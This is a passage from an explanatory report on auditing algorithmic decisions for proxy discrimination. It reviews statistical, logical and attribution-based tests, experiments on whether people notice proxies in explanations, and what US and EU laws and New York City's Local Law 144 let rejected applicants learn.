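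They tried the program on three decision trees. The tree for the Adult data did not include gender, but its first question was about the relationship column. The program reported that question as influential and strongly associated with gender. The program can also repair a model by replacing parts of it with constants. Here it replaced a question about education further down the tree, which reduced the relationship question's influence without removing the question.

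The other two results are weaker. One tree reproduced the rules for promoting firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case. Its final decisions had an association of 0.044 with race, while the separate branches for lieutenants and captains had 0.051 and 0.060. Datta and colleagues take this as a sign that the overall result concealed a link to race, but with only 118 firefighters, differences this small could be due to chance. The third tree was trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, from a dataset that includes an expert's rule explicitly denying credit to unemployed, unmarried women. After the researchers removed gender, the tree first split applicants by whether they were unemployed. Unemployment had an association of only 0.020 with gender, and a lender might defend it as relevant.

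The program can regroup the terms of a sum, so it could in principle find the combined effect of the fourteen weak proxies. But the fourteen proxies and skill can form more than 32,000 groups, and the number doubles with each added input. The program does not combine pieces from different parts of a model, so it can miss many weak proxies scattered across the branches of a tree. It also does not handle deep neural networks, whose formulas would be far too long.

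### Explanations that only one group can satisfy

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic instead of statistics. They define an explanation as a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that contains no fact unnecessary for that guarantee. Their program finds one by dropping each fact in turn and restoring it if the decision could change without it.

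The auditor also supplies background knowledge, meaning rules that hold for all real people. An explanation involves a proxy if it doesn't mention the protected attribute but, given these rules, only members of one group can satisfy it.

Sonna and Grastien give an example from a simplified version of the German Credit data, with ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. A man they call Yahya is classified as a good risk. The explanation lists his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose (a car) and marital status (single), but not his gender. The dataset contains no single women borrowing for a car, so the auditor adds the rule that anyone who is single and borrowing for a car is a man. Under that rule the explanation can apply only to men, so they conclude that the decision involves proxy discrimination.

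The rule is false outside the dataset, since single women do buy cars on credit. The paper's own appendix works through a counterexample, Hawa, a woman recorded as single and borrowing for a car. The conclusion about Yahya is also incomplete. By the paper's definition, a decision is biased only if all of the person's minimal explanations are biased, and the paper gives just one of his.

Sonna and Grastien then judge the same decision to be fair. They look for a matching explanation among women, keeping age, savings and loan duration but replacing "single and borrowing for a car" with "not single". A woman who fits this description is also a good risk, so they consider men and women equally treated. Their judgment assumes, without deriving it from evidence, that being single and borrowing for a car means the same for a man's creditworthiness as not being single does for a woman's.

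The paper also has a more general result about the attribute flip. Whenever the background rules allow a proxy, one can build two models that give the same output for every real person, but only one of which passes the flip test. The models differ only in how they treat people who cannot exist under those rules, so the result of a flip test can depend on cases that never arise.

The logical test works only when the facts about a person establish their group with certainty. It would find nothing in the hiring example, where a high university score makes it very likely, but not certain, that an applicant is a man. So far, the evidence for the test consists of worked examples on one small network.

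### Predicting sex from the attributions

The attributions of many people can reveal a proxy even when one person's attribution does not. In their paper on equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues compute SHAP values for a set of people, leave out those for the protected attribute, and train a second model, called an inspector, to predict the attribute from the rest. If the attributions contain no information about the attribute, the inspector's AUC on new cases should be 0.5, and a statistical test shows whether a higher value could be due to chance. The inspector's weights also indicate which inputs reveal the attribute.

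Using attributions instead of raw inputs matters because an input the model ignores has a marginal SHAP value of zero. In experiments with artificial data, Mougan and colleagues included an input that correlated with the protected attribute but was irrelevant to the outcome. An inspector trained on the raw inputs raised a false alarm, while one trained on the attributions did not.

In the hiring example, each applicant's SHAP values are *S* and 0.6*U*. If skill and *e* follow bell curves, an inspector can reach an AUC of 0.86 from these values, but only 0.68 from the model's scores, where differences in skill partly hide the effect of the university.

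The inspector can also detect proxies formed by combinations of features. It can add up the small signals from fourteen weak proxies and again reach 0.86. It can also detect the pair of yes-or-no answers that agree for every man and disagree for every woman, because their SHAP values can differ by sex. If a model adds a point when the answers agree and subtracts one when they differ, each answer has a SHAP value of +0.5 for men and −0.5 for women.

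An inspector's AUC does not measure how much the proxy matters. If the university score's weight were 0.01 instead of 0.6, its SHAP values would be sixty times smaller but equally easy to sort by sex, and the AUC would still be 0.86. The auditor has to check separately whether the effect is large enough to change decisions.

The type of inspector matters too. In the earlier example where the protected attribute is the square of the model's only input, the logistic regression that Mougan and colleagues used in their experiments would do no better than guessing, but a decision tree would find the pattern easily.

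Mougan and colleagues trained inspectors on American income data to tell racial groups apart, two at a time. The inspectors had higher AUCs when given the model's attributions than when given only its predictions. They relied heavily on education, which Mougan and colleagues call a highly discriminatory proxy, and less on hours worked. This shows that the model used education and that education differed between groups, but an employer might still regard education as a measure of merit.

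Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Responsible AI Assessment*, also train a second model to predict sex, but apply it to altered applicants. For each applicant the main model rejected, they generate altered versions that it would accept. The second model then predicts whether each altered version is a man or a woman. If rejected women have to look like men to be accepted, but rejected men don't have to look like women, the main model may be using a proxy.

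On Adult, the share of changed versions that switched sex differed between men and women by 67 to 74 percentage points for ordinary models. The difference was only 8 points for an adversarially debiased model, but it rose to 54 when the researchers generated the changes with another method. A large difference is also hard to interpret because more men than women in the data have high incomes, so even a model that used only relevant facts could require changes that make a woman's record look more like a typical man's. The changes most closely linked to a switch included more education and longer hours, which an employer could defend.

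### Splitting the gap between groups

As in the hiring example, completeness lets an auditor divide the gap between two groups' average scores among the inputs. Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, presented this method at a workshop in 2020. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in SHAP's documentation, demonstrates it on simulated loans.

The simulation has 10,000 applicants. Men and women are equally likely to default, but the records contain errors that differ by sex. When the records understate women's incomes, the model predicts higher risks for women and the method attributes the gap to income. When the records omit some of the women's defaults, no gap appears, because none of the model's four inputs is related to sex.

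The documentation then adds a fifth input, a "Brand X purchase score" that is related to sex but not to true creditworthiness. The model uses this score to reproduce the pattern of missing defaults, which lowers women's predicted risk, and the method attributes the resulting gap between women and men to the score. The university score gained its weight in the hiring model through the same process.

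The method can also find biases that cancel out on average. If the records omit some of the women's defaults and also understate their job histories, the two errors push predicted risk in opposite directions. The average gap is close to zero, so comparing average scores would reveal neither error, but the SHAP values show a large negative gap from the purchase score and a positive one from job history. Some women, such as those who have never shopped at Brand X, can still be disadvantaged.

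Finally, the developer adds sex to the inputs and retrains the model. The share of the gap attributed to the purchase score moves to sex, while the share attributed to job history does not change. This indicates that the purchase score's share came from errors in the recorded outcomes and job history's share came from errors in the input.

In the hiring example, the same step would show whether the recruiters had penalised women or simply valued universities, which an auditor cannot tell from the formula *S* + 0.6*U* alone. The check requires the training data as well as the model. The retrained model should serve only as a diagnostic, because it takes sex as an input.

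According to SHAP's documentation, if income accounts for the gap, the method cannot be used to determine whether women earned less or the records understated their earnings.

### Neutralising listed proxies and rescoring

An auditor who can submit cases to a model but not look inside it can change the suspected proxies and see whether the decision changes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this into a tool. The auditor supplies a list of protected attributes and proxies. The tool sets each of them to the value of a privileged group, leaves the merit features alone and scores the applicant again:

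shift = original score − score after neutralising

The tool also flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off. In the hiring example, suppose the list contains the university score and the privileged value is 0.6, the average for men. The woman's hiring score then rises from 0.14 to 0.86, so her shift is −0.72. If the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5, the tool flags her rejection. If the list contains only sex, her hiring score stays at 0.14 and the tool flags nothing.

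Barach tested the tool on the Adult dataset, which contains no hiring data, and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. The model was a logistic regression that took recorded sex, race and an indicator for being over forty as inputs, and those three were also the listed proxies. The experiment therefore tested whether the tool can detect the open use of protected attributes, not whether it can find latent proxies.

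Barach defined a biased decision as one that changes when the tool neutralises the listed attributes. The main result is that the size of the shift identified these decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups and 0.883 for distance from the cut-off, which uses no information about protected attributes. A high AUC was almost guaranteed, because the same rescoring produced both the prediction and the correct answer. An auditor who has rescored a case has no need to predict whether the decision changes, because the new score already shows it.

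In a more informative comparison, Barach ranked decisions by the share of their total attribution that belonged to protected attributes. That ranking had an AUC of 0.265, worse than guessing. A protected attribute can account for a large share of the explanation when the applicant is far from the cut-off, and a small share when it decides the outcome.

Rescoring changed 8.0% of the decisions on Adult, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. The rest were acceptances that became rejections, which is odd if the new values are meant to represent the favoured groups. Age may explain this, because the paper codes people over forty as disadvantaged, although older people tend to earn more.

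The tool's explanations do not always account for the full shift either. In the paper's worked example, an applicant's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3 after neutralising, a shift of 38.2 points. The explanation attributes −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race. These total about −21.5, leaving more than two-fifths of the shift unexplained. The tool calculates the shift using the real model but the explanation using a simpler approximation of it, so the two may not match.

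The most useful finding for latent proxies is that gaps in acceptance rates remained after neutralising. Before correction, the model accepted women at 0.078 times the rate of men. Changing every flagged decision raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. For race, the ratio rose from 0.386 to 0.582. Barach attributes the remaining gaps to education, working hours and other merit features that still carry information about sex and race. The gaps could also reflect relevant differences between the groups, and rescoring cannot separate the two explanations. Barach leaves the discovery of unlisted proxies to future work.

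### What each test needs

The tests make different demands on the auditor:

| Test | Access | Demographic data | Causal assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one input | Input data only | Each person's group, or an estimate | None |
| Proxy use inside a model | The complete model | Each person's group | None about how the groups came to differ |
| Logical explanations | The complete model | Enough to establish the background rules | None, but the rules must hold for everyone, and the fairness check needs a match between groups |
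| Inspector | Attributions for many people | Each person's group | None with marginal SHAP |
| Splitting the gap | Attributions for many people, plus training data if the auditor retrains | Each person's group | None for the split, but some to interpret it |
| Neutralising and rescoring | Ability to submit altered cases | Enough to choose the privileged values | Merit features should stay the same when the listed proxies change |

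These tests are easier to run than a structural counterfactual because none of them requires a full causal diagram. However, they cannot show why a group scores differently on an input or whether that difference should count.

Demographic data can be the hardest requirement to meet. Lenders rarely observe race and often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose the estimates average 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where the group's true share is 95% would then appear to have a share of 86%, and the capacity test would miss it unless the auditor lowered the threshold. Sharma gives a formula for lowering it, but the formula fails when the estimate depends on the input being tested, as it does when that input is ZIP code.

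Auditors without access to the model have fewer options. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring how much of the information a decision carries about the protected attribute is also present in a given input. This overlap does not prove that the model used the input.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes CONDOR, a test for auditors who see only the inputs, the protected attribute and the final ranking of applicants. The test removes whatever the inputs can explain from both the ranking and the attribute, then checks whether the remainders are related. If the auditor supplies both skill and university score, these inputs fully explain the hiring model's ranking and the model passes. The model fails if the auditor supplies only skill, because the effect of the university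 score remains.

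## What people and the law take from explanations that name only neutral features

Recruiters, loan officers and rejected applicants cannot run an auditor's tests. They usually have only the explanation for a single decision, which in the hiring example lists skill and university. Researchers have tested whether people notice when an input like university is a proxy for a protected trait. Several laws determine how much an applicant can find out.

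### Women's colleges in loan applications

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the hiring example, reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 Americans, recruited online, to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The profiles came from Prosper, a website for small loans, and listed facts such as occupation and loan size.

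The researchers added either the applicant's gender or a university to each profile. They assigned genders so that men had repaid on time more often than women, and they included women's colleges among the universities. A model trained on these data learned to rate women lower, using gender itself in one version and women's colleges in the other. In both versions, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women whose profiles each participant saw.

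Participants judged ten applicants with the model's prediction on screen, and 206 of them also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed. The researchers then disclosed that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants in the university version also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows how each change affected participants' ratings of the model's fairness and the ratio of women to men they accepted:

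| Change | Fairness rating | Women's acceptance rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| Chart added, gender version | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| Chart added, university version | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, university version with chart | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, university version with chart | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, university version without chart | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |

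People recognised that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed the university. Both versions of the chart led people to accept fewer women and about as many men.

Participants' comments suggest why. Without a chart, they judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With a chart, some adopted the model's assessment of the college and wrote of a women's college graduate that "The applicant didn't go to a good college." A recruiter who saw a negative attribution for a women's college in Amazon's tool might have drawn the same conclusion.

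Disclosing the link mainly undid the harm the chart had done. People who had both a chart and a disclosure rated the model 0.46 points less fair than people who had neither, but their acceptance ratio was only 0.03 higher, which was not a significant difference.

The estimates for disclosure are also less reliable than those for the chart. They compare the same people before and after disclosure, with no comparison group that went without it. A survey between the two rounds also asked everyone about fairness. Even the participants who never saw the college link learned from an example about ZIP codes and race that a model can discriminate through proxies. One of them thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts.

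Goyal and colleagues also report that the chart made decisions more accurate. But they measured accuracy against outcomes they had skewed against women, so decisions that followed the model's bias counted as correct.

### Highlighted words in biographies

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) varied the explanation while keeping the AI's recommendations the same. They asked 600 people whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid a bonus for each correct answer. The AI was right about eight biographies. Its other six recommendations were wrong in ways that matched gender stereotypes: it labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

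A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlighted words from a model that used task-relevant vocabulary, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlighted words from a model that used vocabulary that predicts gender, including "husband", "wife" and pronouns, but also "dance" and "engineering".

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports that participants rated the AI's fairness at an average of 3.53 out of 5 when it highlighted task-relevant words and 2.54 when it highlighted gendered ones, on a scale starting at 1. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gendered words.

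The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences were not significant. But the explanations changed how errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlighting halved that gap to 9.7 points, because people changed more of the AI's predictions for women from teacher to professor, whether or not the AI was wrong. Task-relevant highlighting widened the gap.

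People therefore judged the AI by the words they could see, even though its recommendations were identical. This matters for proxies because a list of neutral-looking words can make biased advice seem fair. But the experiment did not test whether people can spot a proxy. The researchers chose biographies on which both models made the same mistakes, and did not report how much the task-relevant words revealed about gender. The gendered condition also mixed obvious words with subtle ones, so it is unclear whether "dance" alone would have aroused suspicion.

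### More information and direct warnings

Adding accurate information can make matters worse. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds.

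The researchers showed each of 83 people eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and the exam results of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

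People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the rule, although every profile showed race and gender. The groups were small, and their ratings of the model's gender bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly. The model used protected attributes directly, so its users should have had an easier task than users of a model with a latent proxy.

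In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision-Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's bias directly. Forty-eight people without legal training made parole decisions under three conditions, in varying order: with no help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a display of the AI's ethnic bias. Their decisions with the display were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than their unaided decisions, but only marginally less biased than their decisions with the recommendation alone.

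The researchers generated the bias displays at random and balanced the AI's recommendations so that they favoured no group. They also gave the same criminal histories to people of each race and sex and reassigned names and ages at random, which removed proxies from the data. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a warning when there is no proxy to find.

Having a person review the model's recommendations does not reliably correct its bias either. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated AI advice and AI-written résumés, in which people's choices followed the bias in the advice. But in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026), recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those of recruiters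 alone or the AI alone. The extra search may explain this result, since it let recruiters do more than accept or reject the AI's choices. Both findings concern recommendations, so they do not show what effect adding an explanation would have.

### Job counsellors and HR managers

Two studies tested explanations on employment professionals. Neither tested proxies, but both show how these professionals use a list of reasons.

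Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, ran a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. A model rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six inputs with the most important SHAP values, while 77 at three other centres saw only the rating. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

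The model associated a college education with higher risk, whereas counsellors tended to believe it lowered risk. Among 5,728 people whom the model rated as high-risk, showing SHAP values reduced the accuracy of the final assessment by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not on the list and by about 14 points when it was. Most of the additional loss of accuracy came from cases where counsellors changed the rating. Wan and colleagues think the disagreement over college distracted counsellors from other relevant facts.

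The researchers randomised whole job centres, and only six took part, so differences between centres could account for some of the effect. The study measured accuracy rather than fairness and did not examine whether college education stood in for a protected attribute. It does show that counsellors did not simply accept an input that the explanation presented as important. These counsellors had firm opinions and acted on them, whereas people in Goyal and colleagues' experiment who had no firm opinion of a college tended to adopt the model's assessment of it.

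In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), Kalff and Simbeck tested whether explanations help HR managers understand a recruiting tool. They showed 410 managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked three applicants, then a version with one of three explanations: a list of important features, a "what if?" statement about what would change an applicant's rank, or the general ranking criteria. Managers rated each dashboard on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, then judged five factual statements about it, with "you can't tell" as a possible answer.

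All three explanations raised the ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but understanding mostly did not improve. With the ranking criteria, managers at every level of self-reported AI knowledge gave fewer correct answers. With the "what if?" statements, the score of the least knowledgeable managers fell from 2.93 correct answers to 2.36. Only the list of important features improved any group's score, raising that of the most knowledgeable managers from 1.98 to 3.35. That group had started unusually low, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean.

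The explanations mentioned salary expectations, experience and qualifications, and none of the questions were about discrimination, so the study does not show whether HR managers would recognise a proxy. But it gives a reason not to treat their satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that they understood it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, an American lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough of a reason.

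Suppose a lender used the formula *S* + 0.6*U*, with *S* now measuring ability to repay, and refused anyone who scored below 0.5. The woman from the hiring example scores 0.14. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose the reasons it gives for a refusal. The lender can pick the inputs on which her points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

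Her university puts her 0.36 points below average by the first method and, if *S* and *e* follow bell curves, about 0.5 points below by the second. She is above average on *S* either way, so the notice would give her university as the only reason.

Such a notice would satisfy the rule if it named the input clearly. The commentary requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, even when an applicant can't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. Lenders do not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

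The notice would reveal less if the lender used the fourteen weak proxies. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful, and a notice naming four of the proxies would account for only about 0.1 of the 0.37 points she lost.

If the applicant knows that her university was the reason, she has something specific to challenge, but she doesn't yet have evidence that the lender treated women worse. To argue that the input disadvantages women as a group, she needs other applicants' results broken down by sex. Outside home loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's sex or race, so the lender might not have those figures.

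Her legal basis for such an argument is also uncertain. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate-impact claims, which are based on a rule's unequal effects. An applicant would have to check whether that change has taken effect. If it has, she could still claim that the lender deliberately treated women differently, but a notice that names her university would not help her much with that.

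### Varying a person's data: the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient.

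The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

A notice that named only university ranking would probably be insufficient, because it would not explain how the firm used the ranking. If the firm in the hiring example interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5, it could add that the woman would have got an interview with a university score of 0. That statement is accurate, easy to understand and close to what the Court described.

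It would still not reveal the proxy. The Court referred to variations in the personal data that the company took into account, and the firm's formula does not use sex. If the woman asked whether changing only her sex would have changed the result, the accurate answer would be no. The ruling does not require the firm to work out which university she would have attended as a man, nor does it clearly entitle her to learn why the formula gives weight to the university.

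The ruling could help her indirectly. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority that saw the formula could ask for the scores of other applicants and compare men with women.

The right also covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If a recruiter gives a score little weight, the hiring decision might fall outside the rule.

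In a European discrimination claim, the applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though an employer's refusal to give any information can count in the applicant's favour. If a firm accurately tells a woman that it rejected her because of her university, it has given her information, so she can't rely on a refusal to support her claim.

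### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on an AI system's output, whether made by a person or fully automated. It applies to listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and most assessments of creditworthiness. People can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

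The Act does not define "main elements". In the woman's case, a firm could reasonably say that the system scored her skill and university, that her university score brought her below the cut-off, and that a recruiter followed the recommendation. This would probably satisfy Article 86. "University ranking" alone would not, because it leaves out the system's role. As with the data protection right, the explanation would give her an input to challenge but no comparison between men and women.

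It is less clear whether she can use this right in December 2026. The Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would postpone much of the regime for the listed high-risk uses, to December 2027 at the latest. It would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which Article 86 relies on. The answer therefore depends on the amendment's final text.

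Other parts of the Act could address the proxy before anyone applied for a job. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggests that policymakers may also expect developers to find and remove strong proxies. Such an examination might identify the university score as a proxy, but Article 10 does not entitle applicants to see the results.

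### Selection rates in New York City

Federal law gives rejected American job applicants no general right to reasons. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish results for groups instead. An employer may use a covered automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The published audit summary must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations matter because, as Popoola and Sheppard note, an audit of one attribute at a time can miss discrimination against a subgroup such as Black women.

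For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. In the hiring example, if skill and *e* follow bell curves, 63% of men and 37% of women score above the median of zero. The impact ratio for women is therefore 0.59, well below the regulators' rule of thumb of 0.8.

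An explanation naming only university ranking would not satisfy the audit requirement, because the audit must report rates, not reasons. The employer must also tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it. An accurate notice listing skill and university would meet this second requirement without mentioning that the university score is related to sex.

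Local Law 144 would therefore give the woman a published figure showing that the tool favours men, which the other three laws would not. With that figure and the list of characteristics, she could ask whether the university score causes the gap. She could also use the figure to support a claim of disparate impact, but it would not prove one, since the employer could argue that its criteria are relevant to the job. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.59 and keep using the tool.

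The published figure may also describe applicants other than those who competed with her, because auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool and can use test data when there are too few real cases. The city's rules also exempt a tool if another criterion counts at least as much as its output and the output does not overrule human conclusions. An employer that considers its tool exempt publishes no figure.
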